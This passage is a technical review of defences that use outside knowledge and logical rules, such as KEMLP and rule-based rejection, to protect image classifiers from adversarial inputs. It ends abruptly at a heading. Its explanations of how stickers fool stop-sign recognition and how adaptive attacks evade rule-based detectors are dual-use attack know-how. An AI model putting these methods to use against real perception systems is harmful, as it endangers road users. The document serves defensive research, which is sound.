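# Using Commonsense and Outside Knowledge to Defend Machine Learning Systems against Adversarial Inputs

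## What adversarial inputs are and why outside knowledge might help

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes an early case in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a truck, and a neural network classified the truck as an ostrich, although a person could see no change. Researchers have since proposed many defences, some of which compare the model's output with information that its training examples did not supply, such as the fact that American stop signs are octagonal.

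### A stop sign with stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A classifier trained on 17 common American road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph, as the researchers intended, though it recognised the clean sign each time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a smartphone camera mounted on the car, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

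The researchers found the sticker pattern by optimisation, adjusting the stickers' colours step by step to lower a loss function, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the label the attacker wants. A pattern computed for a single photograph might fail at another distance or in other light, so they averaged the loss over many real photographs and synthetic variations of the sign. They used a mask to confine the changes to chosen areas of the sign and added a penalty to discourage colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

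The experiment had limits. The researchers knew the classifier's architecture and all its parameters, and they cropped each image by hand before classification. When they cropped pseudo-randomly, the attack's average success rate against this classifier fell to 70%. They also attacked only a classifier, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the scene as well as classify it.

Evidence from real cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, made without access to the system's inner workings. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and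 car, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably. The researchers attribute much of the attacks' failure to the cars' software, which remembers a detected sign until the car has passed it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the attacker must prevent detection at every moment when it could occur, and planting a fake sign easier, because one false detection is enough. Tests on the recognition model alone would have revealed neither effect.

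### Small changes and visible ones

The sticker attack is a physical attack, an alteration made to the real object or its surroundings. Much of the literature studies a more abstract case, the bounded perturbation, in which the attacker may change any pixel of a digital image as long as the total change stays below a limit. If x is the image, y its true label, f the model and L the loss (here a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label), the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

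maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The l_p norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The l_0 norm counts the altered pixels, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit on small colour images is an l_∞ change of 0.031, or 8 steps on a scale of 256. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

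The limit makes results comparable, but it is a doubtful model of what attackers do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that shifting a picture by one pixel is a large change under any l_p norm but trivial to the eye. They add that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knowing that stop signs are octagonal also wouldn't help a car that can't see the octagon. It would need different knowledge, such as a map of where stop signs stand.

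### The argument for outside knowledge and its two conditions

A person who looks at the sign with stickers still sees an octagon with the word STOP on it. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) start from this human resilience in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, and their system combines many rules about road signs. Suppose a system runs the main model, which is the classifier that needs protection, alongside an auxiliary model that recognises only octagons. If the main model outputs "Speed Limit 45" while the auxiliary model detects an octagon, one of them must be wrong, because American speed limit signs are rectangles. The system can detect this conflict without any information about the stickers or how they were produced. This is the idea's main attraction, because a model trained to withstand one type of attack typically remains weak against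 others.

The argument holds only if the knowledge rules out the attacker's wrong answer and the alteration that fools the main model does not also falsify the evidence for that knowledge.

Whether a fact rules out an answer depends on exactly how the fact is stated. "Every stop sign is an octagon" does not contradict the output "Speed Limit 45" for an octagonal sign, because the rule restricts only what may count as a stop sign. To catch the sticker attack, the system needs a rule such as "every octagonal sign is a stop sign" or "every speed limit sign is a rectangle". Eykholt and colleagues also altered a Right Turn warning sign so that the classifier would label it a stop sign. It did so in 11 of 15 positions, and in three of the other four it output "Added Lane", a similar-looking warning sign. A rule about shape could catch the stop sign errors but not the "Added Lane" errors.

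The condition on evidence is harder to meet. Stickers in the middle of a sign leave its outline intact, so a detector that follows edges would probably still find the octagon. But an attacker who knows about that detector can put stickers on the corners, or search for a pattern that fools both models at once. Even an attacker who ignores the detector may fool it by accident, because adversarial inputs often transfer. An image made to fool one neural network will often fool another with a different design and different training data. Replacing the auxiliary network with hand-written code might not solve the problem, because attackers may be able to fool hand-crafted classifiers too, as Gilmer and colleagues note.

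The same difficulty appears in the theory. Gürel and colleagues prove that their combined system beats the main model alone, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the models err independently. Given the true label and whether the input is clean or attacked, an error by one model must not make an error by another more likely. An attacker who optimises a single alteration against all the models is trying to make them err together, which the assumption rules out.

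### Forms of knowledge, detection and correction

Mumuni and Mumuni list several forms of outside knowledge: mathematical equations such as physical laws, graphs that link entities by named relations, logical rules, probabilistic relations, and the general knowledge that large pretrained models absorb from text and images on the web. Large outside image collections also count, because they show what natural pictures look like beyond the main model's training set. People can inspect written rules, but an expert has to write them. A pretrained model provides far broader knowledge, but it is itself a neural network, so it is again unclear whether the condition on evidence holds.

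When outputs conflict, a system can flag or reject the suspect input (detection) or replace the wrong output with a better one (correction). Detection requires only that the outputs cannot all be true. Correction also requires determining which output is false, so in the stop sign example the system needs grounds to trust the octagon detector over the main model. Rejecting the stop sign input prevents a wrong label but leaves the car without the information that it should stop, so the car also needs a safe response to the alarm.

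### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows all the inner workings of the system, in a grey-box attack some of them, and in a black-box attack none. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and observe outputs. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the adversarial input on a substitute model and then uses it on the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole defended system.

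When a system has several parts, these labels need to specify which part the attacker knows about. An attacker may know every parameter of the main model but not know that an octagon detector exists. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) separated such cases by testing detectors against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, the limited-knowledge attacker knows how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector, and the perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector as well. In *SoK*, a systematisation of the research on attacker knowledge, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) further divide this knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. They find that information about the model helps attackers most, but that transfer attacks can become almost as potent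 when the attacker knows enough about the training data or the training process.

Mumuni and Mumuni acknowledge that attacks have succeeded against checks of which objects appear together. They still consider such checks effective in practice, because the attacker must know the target model's data distribution and what the defender counts as context. Those requirements do make an attack harder. But many of the facts that knowledge-based defences rely on are common knowledge, which weakens this common argument for them. An attacker can guess, for example, that a road sign system might check that stop signs are octagonal.

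### Measuring a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a particular attack. If 470 of 1,000 attacked images receive the right label, robust accuracy is 47%. The figure depends on the attack as much as on the defence, because a weaker attack leaves more images correctly classified. Certified accuracy avoids this problem for perturbations within a given radius, because it rests on a proof that none of them changes the answer.

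Papers on detection usually report ROC-AUC. A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacked inputs but also flags more clean ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacked inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged, for every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

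A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector that gives only a yes or a no, catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has a ROC-AUC of 0.95. If it examines 10,000 images, 20 of them attacked, it catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 499 of the 9,980 clean images, so fewer than 4% of its 518 alarms are genuine. On a road, where almost every sign is clean, an operator would soon switch it off. ROC-AUC is also measured on one fixed set of attacked images, and an attacker who knows the detector will produce different ones.

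### The record of broken defences

Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 show how often a defence's original evaluation overstated its robustness, which is why researchers now insist on adaptive attacks. Most of the defences examined in these studies used statistical or architectural methods without outside knowledge, so the results do not settle whether such knowledge helps.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and evaded all ten. One method trained a second network to separate clean images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran an ordinary attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the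 undefended classifier. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, it could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of clean images.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the pattern by who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the attack method produces a fixed population of images that a defender can learn to recognise. If the attacker moves second and computes each image from the defender's own models, the defender has no fixed population to learn from.

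Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They broke six completely and one partially. Those seven had made the gradient, which attacks use to decide how to change an input, useless or misleading, which hid the weakness from standard attacks without removing it. Where a defence contained a step without a usable gradient, the researchers ran that step as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If-then rules and hard thresholds in knowledge-based defences also lack useful gradients, so a standard attack may fail against such a system even if the knowledge contributes nothing.

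The two defences that did not depend on this effect both used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs made against it as it learns. In the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, each training step searches for the worst perturbation within the limit, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, this model kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs at an l_∞ limit of 0.031, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for it. It gave limited protection against perturbations measured by other norms, a gap that outside knowledge might fill.

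By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined from leading conferences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the original ones. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defence end to end wherever possible, and they found that one or two components of a complicated defence often determine whether it can be broken.

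To interpret any later result, a reader therefore needs to know which components the attacker knew, which ones the attack targeted, and whether the attacker optimised the input against all of them together. If an attacker on the stop sign system has full access to the main model but computes stickers against that model alone, the test covers only attackers who ignore the defence, even if the paper calls it "white-box". If the attacker fools the main model on some images and the octagon detector on others, both parts are fallible, but it is still unknown whether one set of stickers can defeat both. The informative test is to search for a single alteration that makes the main model output "Speed Limit 45" and the auxiliary model report a rectangle. If that search succeeds only with larger or more conspicuous stickers, the defence has made the attack harder, and the increase in size measures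 how much.

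## Logical rules that combine several classifiers

The Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP) applies the stop sign argument in a working system that corrects outputs instead of only raising an alarm. Gürel and colleagues run the main model alongside auxiliary models, link their outputs with logical rules, learn a weight for each rule, and use the weighted total to choose the answer. Weighting the rules allows for exceptions. If a detector missed the octagon on a dirty or half-hidden stop sign, a strict rule would reject the sign. In KEMLP, the broken rule only lowers the score for "stop sign", and evidence from the other models can offset this.

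### Permissive and preventative rules

Suppose the system only has to decide whether a sign is a stop sign, and let y = 1 mean that it is. The main model outputs its answer, s₀, which is 1 or 0. Each auxiliary model checks for one feature and outputs s = 1 if it finds it and s = 0 otherwise.

A permissive model recognises a feature s that is sufficient for the answer y, so its rule is s ⇒ y (s implies y). For example, a sign with the word STOP on it is a stop sign. A preventative model recognises a necessary feature, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign, so its rule is y ⇒ s. Permissive rules can correct the main model when it misses a stop sign, and preventative rules can correct it when it mistakes another sign, such as an altered speed limit sign, for a stop sign.

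KEMLP joins the rules in a factor graph, which expresses a probability as a product of small functions called factors, each depending on only a few variables. Here each factor links one model's output to the system's final answer, o. A factor is 1 if the output and the answer agree with the rule and 0 if they conflict:

- The main model's factor is 1 when o = s₀.
- A permissive factor is 0 only when the model finds its feature (s = 1) and the answer is no (o = 0).
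- A preventative factor is 0 only when the answer is yes (o = 1) and the model does not find its feature (s = 0).

The score of an answer is the sum of the weights of all factors that equal 1, plus a bias for that answer. The system then converts the two scores into a probability:

P(o = 1) = exp(score of yes) / (exp(score of yes) + exp(score of no)).

With more than two classes, the system computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest. It learns the weights by maximum likelihood, adjusting them to make the correct labels of the training images as probable as possible.

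### A worked example

This example uses a real stop sign and three models with invented weights: the main model (weight 2), a permissive detector for the word STOP (weight 3) and a preventative octagon detector (weight 1.5). Both biases are 0. The table shows the result when an attacker fools different sets of models.

| Fooled models | Score for "stop" | Score against | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
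| None | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Main model | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| Main model and text detector | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.12 |
| Main model and octagon detector | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| All three | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.03 |

When only the main model fails, "stop" gets 3 from the text rule and "not stop" gets 2 from the main model. The octagon rule adds 1.5 to both scores, because a stop sign must be an octagon but other signs may be octagons too. A satisfied necessary condition therefore favours neither answer, and the text detector alone outweighs the main model.

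Subtracting one score from the other makes this explicit. The difference in favour of "stop" is

D = b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ),

where b is the difference between the two biases, i runs over the permissive models and j over the preventative ones. The probability of "stop" is 1 / (1 + exp(−D)). The main model always pushes one way or the other. A permissive model adds its weight only when it finds its feature, and a preventative model subtracts its weight only when it does not. A learned bias can make a missing word STOP count against the sign, but it shifts D by the same amount for every image.

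An attacker can also use the formula, by aiming to push D below zero. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a later system with two of the same authors, argues that an attacker must fool several models and also keep their wrong outputs logically consistent. With weighted rules, the attacker doesn't always need that consistency. If the attacker fools the main model and the octagon detector, the text rule requires a stop sign and the octagon rule forbids one, so no answer satisfies both. The system still outputs "not stop" because that answer scores higher.

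In the reverse attack, the main model labels a speed limit sign as a stop sign, while both detectors correctly find nothing. The main model contributes 2 and the missing octagon subtracts 1.5, so "stop" still wins with a probability of 0.62. A preventative model can't overturn an error if its weight is too small, even when it is correct. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) works through the same case in a related system that uses the models' confidence instead of a yes or no. In its example, the main model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and the octagon detector gives an octagon a probability of 0. The corrected probability of "stop" is 0.9 / (0.1eʷ + 0.9), where w is the weight of the octagon rule, and it falls below one half only if w is greater than about 2.2.

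### What the theorems assume

Gürel and colleagues describe each auxiliary model by two rates. The truth rate, α, is how often the model pushes towards the right answer when its rule allows it to, and the false rate, ε, is how often it pushes towards the wrong one. (This ε is not the perturbation limit.) For the text detector, α is the share of stop signs on which it finds the word STOP, and ε is the share of other signs on which it wrongly finds that word. For the octagon detector, α is the share of other signs on which it finds no octagon, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon.

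Under the theory's assumptions, the best weight for an auxiliary model is at least log(α(1 − ε) / ((1 − α)ε)), where α is the lower of the model's truth rates on clean and attacked inputs, and ε is the higher of its false rates on them. A text detector with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 on both kinds of input has a weight of about 5.1. If an attack cuts α to 0.5, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 2.9. Models that keep working under attack therefore get more weight, provided that the training data include examples of how they behave under attack.

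The simplest theorem assumes n permissive and n preventative models that all have the same α and ε, on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. The two classes are equally common, and the main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. The theorem then states that

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²),

where accuracy is an average over clean and attacked inputs. With n = 5, which means ten auxiliary models, the bound is 0.92 if the gap α − ε is 0.5 and only 0.10 if the gap is 0.1. The proof takes half of the inputs to be attacked, which gives the main model a weight of zero. The theorem thus describes a majority vote among the auxiliary models, with no contribution from the model they protect.

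The exponent in the published bound also appears to be twice too large. The proof applies a standard inequality as if n votes entered the total, but 2n do. With the correct count, the inequality gives a bound of 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), which is 0.71 and 0.05 for the two gaps. With 20 models of each kind, α = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, the wrong answer wins the vote with probability about 0.00017, which exceeds the maximum of 0.000045 allowed by the published bound. Accuracy still approaches 1 as the number of models grows, but more slowly than the published bound implies.

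A more serious limitation is the assumption that the models err independently. Suppose that each of ten models is right on 75% of inputs. If they err independently, more than half of them are right on about 92% of inputs. If they all fail on the same inputs because the same alteration fools them all, a majority vote is right on only 75%, and adding more models of the same kind would not improve it.

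A joint attack can also shrink the gap. Gürel and colleagues consider a positive gap a natural result of how they construct the rules, but the gap depends on how the detectors perform, which a true rule about signs doesn't guarantee. A stop sign with stickers on its corners is still an octagon, so the rule remains true even if the detector misses the octagon and its false rate rises. The theory treats the rates as fixed, but an attacker who knows the system can choose inputs that make them worse.

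### The road sign system

The experiments use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of 43 types of road sign. Gürel and colleagues selected 12 common types that look clearly different, because writing rules for all 43 would have required much more engineering. Their subset has 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images, cropped to the sign and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For the sticker attack, they replaced the German stop signs with stop signs from LISA, an American road sign dataset.

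Each type of sign has one permissive and one preventative rule. The preventative rules all concern the border's shape and colour. Six types, including the stop sign, have a border that no other type in the subset shares, so their permissive rules also use the border. For example, if the sign is an octagon, it must be a stop sign. The other six types share two borders, so their permissive rules use the content, such as the digits 50 or an arrow. If an attacker turns "Speed Limit 20" into "Speed Limit 120", the border rules fit both answers, and only the digit reader can help distinguish them.

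The full system has 19 models: the main model, eight preventative border models, six permissive border models, three permissive models for blank circles and arrows, and one digit reader. Before the image reaches an auxiliary network, a conventional algorithm called GrabCut separates the sign from its background. For a border model, the system then keeps only the border pixels. For a content model, it keeps the inside of the sign and extracts the outlines with an edge detector. A neural network performs the final step, and the 17 yes-or-no auxiliary models have the same basic architecture as the main model.

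With this design, the two rules' errors are unlikely to be independent. For a stop sign, both rules depend on the octagonal border, and both border models receive pixels selected by GrabCut. The researchers trained the models differently, so that the permissive one produces few false positives and the preventative one few false negatives. But an alteration that makes GrabCut select the wrong region could cause both models to fail at once. A detector for the word STOP would have provided more independent evidence, but the system doesn't have one.

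The road sign system also has too few rules for a second theorem, which gives a condition under which KEMLP must beat the main model. For a single yes-or-no decision with one rule of each kind, even perfect auxiliary models can't satisfy the published condition unless the main model's average accuracy over clean and attacked inputs is below about 4%. If the main model is right on every clean input and 5% of attacked ones, half of the inputs are attacked, and the gap is 0.5, the condition requires 15 rules of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP may well beat the main model without meeting it, but for the road sign system the evidence has to come from the experiments.

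Learning the weights was also difficult because the main model is almost perfect on clean images, so ordinary training gave it so much weight that the rules had no effect. The researchers therefore added artificial attacked examples in which they flipped the main model's output at random and left the auxiliary outputs unchanged. The share of these examples, β, reflects how common the defender expects attacks to be. Because only the main model's output is corrupted in these examples, the learned weights suit an attacker who ignores the auxiliary models but are not adjusted for one who targets them.

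Someone also has to write the rules. *Inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from examples, might reduce that work. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) applies it to stop signs, using facts about colour, shape, text and digits that an earlier stage extracts from the image. Learned rules would still depend on that extraction.

### Results

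Gürel and colleagues tested seven versions of the main model, each both alone and inside KEMLP. One was a plain classifier with the architecture that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked. Four were adversarially trained with l_∞ limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps on the 256-step pixel scale. The other two were trained on images with an adversarial patch of 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels covering part of the sign.

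The paper's total of 46 attacks and corruptions includes many variants of the same attacks. Fourteen attack settings appear three times each, each time with a different assumption about what the attacker can access. Four of the fourteen are bounded perturbations, and the other ten add optimised patterns that resemble fog, snow, JPEG artefacts, striped textures or elastic distortion. The remaining four of the 46 are the sticker attack and three corruptions that involve no attacker (fog, contrast and brightness).

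On 40 stop sign images with the stickers, the plain classifier got 2 right (5%) alone and 35 right (87.5%) inside KEMLP. Its clean accuracy was 100% in both cases. The researchers pasted the sticker pattern of Eykholt and colleagues onto the images digitally, so they did not test different distances, angles or lighting. The classifier trained on 5 by 5 patches got 36 right without any rules, one more than the plain classifier got with them, and all 40 right inside KEMLP.

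The next table shows accuracy in percent under bounded l_∞ attacks on the main model. The adversarially trained classifier is the one with a training limit of 16.

| Attack limit | Plain, alone | Plain, in KEMLP | Adversarially trained, alone | Adversarially trained, in KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.38 | 98.28 | 84.54 | 94.68 |
| 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 78.58 | 91.64 |
| 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 71.89 | 85.55 |
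| 16 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 55.99 | 67.98 |
| 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 19.55 | 32.61 |

The rules lowered the plain classifier's clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. For the adversarially trained classifier, they restored 10 of the points of clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. At a limit of 8, the plain classifier with rules did about as well under attack as the adversarially trained classifier alone, and its clean accuracy was far better. However, the comparison favours KEMLP because the attack on the adversarially trained classifier used the gradients of the entire defence, while the attack on KEMLP used those of only one of its 19 models.

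Perturbations aimed at the main model probably also disturb the auxiliary models or the extraction step before them. In the bottom rows, when the limit rises from 16 to 32, the plain classifier, which has little accuracy left to lose, drops by about 10 points, while KEMLP drops by 23. If the perturbation affected only the main model, KEMLP should have lost less accuracy than the main model, or at least not more than twice as much.

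The gains extended to attacks that none of the classifiers had trained on. Under the stronger JPEG attack, the plain classifier improved from 27% to 63%. The classifier trained on 7 by 7 patches improved from under 4% to 61%, the largest gain against any attack in this group. This supports the claim that rules about signs are less specific to one type of attack than adversarial training is. Results were mixed for ordinary corruptions. The plain classifier gained about 15 points under changed contrast but only 2 in fog, probably because fog also hides the signs' borders and contents.

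### What the attacks targeted

Gürel and colleagues report in their appendix that they could not run a standard white-box attack on the whole system, because some of its components have no usable gradient. They used three substitutes. The first, a white-box attack, computed perturbations from the main model's gradients and ignored the rest of the system. The second, a black-box attack, did the same with a copy of the main model trained on the same data. The third, also a black-box attack, used a copy of the whole pipeline made by distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing system.

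The attack on the distilled copy of the pipeline comes closest to an adaptive attack, but the copy probably contained very little of the pipeline's logic. It was a single network with the main model's architecture, trained on the original clean training images with labels from KEMLP. KEMLP labels about 98% of clean test images correctly, so its labels on the training images were presumably almost the same as the true ones. A network trained on them would be nearly an ordinary sign classifier, and it would learn little about how KEMLP resolves conflicts between the main model and the border models, because clean images rarely produce them.

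The results fit this explanation. At a limit of 8, KEMLP with the plain classifier kept 76% accuracy against the attack on the distilled pipeline and 72% against the white-box attack on the main model. An attack that had captured the weaknesses of the whole system should have lowered accuracy more than an attack on the main model alone, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because they use different values of β. Gürel and colleagues take the similar pattern across the three settings as a sign that the robustness does not come only from hidden gradients. The pattern does make hidden gradients less likely to be the only cause for the main model, but none of the three attacks included the auxiliary models in its optimisation.

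Under black-box attacks, the rules often helped little when the main model was already adversarially trained, and in a few cases they lowered accuracy. With a training limit of 16 and an attack limit of 32, accuracy under the attack from the copied main model was 73.2% for the main model alone and 70.5% for KEMLP. In that case, the auxiliary models were apparently overruling a main model that was more reliable than they were.

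All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried eleven values of β between 0 and 1 and reported the best results, which came at 0.8 for white-box bounded attacks, 0.4 for the stickers, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and ordinary corruptions. A real defender has to set the weights before knowing which attack will come. One figure in the paper holds β at 0.5 for all 46 cases and still shows broad improvements, so the benefit does not depend on tuning for each attack, although its size may. The loss of accuracy on clean images is also less certain than two decimal places suggest, because the tables give the plain classifier's clean accuracy inside KEMLP as 98.28% at both β = 0.8 and β = 0.2, even though the two settings should produce different weights.

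Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the full pipeline. The missing gradients are not a strong reason to expect one to fail. An attacker could approximate GrabCut and the edge detector with smooth functions, as Athalye and colleagues did when attacking other defences. The auxiliary networks are differentiable, and replacing their yes-or-no outputs with confidences turns D into a loss function for the whole system. GrabCut might still remove part of the perturbation before it reaches those networks. But *Keep on Swimming* (2024) describes an attack designed for systems whose early stages can destroy perturbations. On a different image pipeline, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 25% for earlier methods.

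In the sticker experiment, the rules often corrected errors caused by an attacker who ignored them. The experiment did not include a joint search against the main model and both border models, so it does not show how much harder the rules make an attack that targets them too.

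## Rules built into training and used to reject inputs

KEMLP applies its rules to the outputs of separately trained models. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) instead train a single network to make predictions that satisfy a set of rules, then reject any input for which the predictions break those rules too badly. The network is a multi-label classifier, which gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, so one picture can be labeled both "cat" and "animal".

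### From a rule to a penalty

In ordinary logic, the rule "a cat is an animal" is either satisfied or broken, but a network outputs scores. Melacci and colleagues therefore convert each rule into a number that measures how badly the scores break it. Let c be the score for "cat" and a the score for "animal". The rule fails when "cat" is true and "animal" is false, so the penalty is the score for "cat" times the score for "not animal":

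c(1 − a).

Logicians call this use of multiplication for "and" the product t-norm. It also works for longer rules, so the penalty for "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird" is f × e × (1 − b), where f, e and b are the scores for "flies", "lays eggs" and "bird".

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a motorbike so that "cat" scores 0.9 and "animal" scores 0.2. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a system that rejects any input with a penalty above 0.5 rejects the picture. If the attacker also raises "animal" to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the system accepts the picture as a cat.

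The penalty changes smoothly with the scores, so training can reduce it by following its gradient. At the first pair of scores, raising "animal" by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.09, and lowering "cat" by 0.1 lowers it by 0.08. The rule doesn't determine which score is wrong. An attacker can follow the same gradient, without the approximations needed to attack all of KEMLP.

### Training on unlabelled images

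Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss on the known labels + λ × average rule penalty over all training images.

An image's rule penalty is the weighted sum of its penalties for all the rules, and λ sets how much the rules count relative to the labels.

The rules matter mainly when labels are missing, because in a completely labelled training set every picture labelled "cat" would also be labelled "animal". In one of the experiments, 70% of the training images had no labels, and each of the others lacked 90% of its labels. The network can't learn from an unlabelled picture whether it shows a cat, but it can learn not to answer "cat" without "animal". It thus learns to obey the rules in regions of the input space that the labelled examples don't cover.

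The detector depends on the rules not being enforced far from the training images. Adversarial inputs often lie away from natural images, where the network's scores may break the rules. If the network obeyed the rules equally well there, the penalty could not be used to detect these inputs. Melacci and colleagues call this condition "pairing". It creates a tension in the method, because training that makes the labels agree everywhere would also disable the detector.

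An attacker can also satisfy every "if-then" rule by pushing all the scores to zero, because a rule about cats applies only when the model detects a cat. The researchers therefore added rules requiring at least one label to apply.

### Datasets and rules

The experiments used three image collections. The main labels are the ones the attacker tries to change.

| Dataset | Labels (main labels) | Training images | Typical rule |
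|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 33 (7) | 5,808 | A tawny carnivore with black stripes is a tiger |
| CIFAR-100 | 120 (100) | 40,000 | A rose is a flower |
| PASCAL-Part | 64 (20) | 7,072 | A motorbike has a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle |

All the networks started from ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on a large photo collection. The researchers retrained either its last layer alone or its last convolutional layer as well. In the version with both layers retrained, rule training cut the average penalty on clean ANIMALS test images from 0.375 to 0.090. On CIFAR-100, it also raised that version's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, from 59.3% to 64.0%.

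The researchers set the rejection threshold so that the system rejected about 10% of clean validation images, which is a high false alarm rate for a system that is rarely attacked. On ANIMALS, the system rejected more clean images at lower thresholds and let more attacks through at higher ones.

### An attack that includes the rules

The adaptive attack searches for a small change to the image that minimises

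score of the weakest correct label − score of the strongest wrong label + α × rule penalty.

The two label scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to values between 0 and 1. The attack caps these scores so that it does not keep pushing a label that has already flipped. It ignores the rules when α is zero, but when α is higher it looks for a wrong answer in which the other labels are consistent with the wrong one.

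In one example, the attack first changed the system's label for a picture from albatross to ostrich, which raised the penalty above the rejection threshold. It then adjusted the other labels until the penalty fell below the threshold again and the system accepted the picture.

### Results

The next table gives the more extensively retrained network's percentage accuracy on the main labels. The unaware attacker computed the attack on a substitute network and ignored the rules. The aware attacker had access to the real network and all the rules. The limits on the l_2 norm were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

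| System | ANIMALS, clean | ANIMALS, unaware | ANIMALS, aware | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, unaware | CIFAR-100, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 59.4 | 48.4 | 29.0 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 31.4 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 88.9 | 39.3 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 31.1 |
| Both | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |

Unlike the usual measure of robust accuracy, these figures count a rejected adversarial input as correct, so a system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. Rejecting a random tenth of the inputs would raise the rule-trained CIFAR-100 network's score from 31.4% to about 38%, slightly above the rule check's score against the aware attacker. On ANIMALS, the same random rejection would raise the score from 31.7% to only about 39%, far below the 60.7% that the rules achieved.

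The CIFAR-100 perturbations were also tiny. An l_2 change of 0.03 is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by about 8 steps out of 256. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that the aware attack always evades detection if the perturbation is large enough. On ANIMALS, the attacker needed a larger perturbation to damage a rule-trained network as much as one trained without rules. On CIFAR-100, this held only for small perturbations.

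The researchers compared the rules with Neural Rejection, a detector that uses no outside knowledge and rejects images whose internal representation is unlike that of the training images. On ANIMALS, Neural Rejection scored 91.0% against the unaware attacker and 37.3% against the aware one, close to the figures for rule-based rejection alone. The rules had a clear advantage only when the network had also trained on them.

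### How much ignorance of the rules costs the attacker

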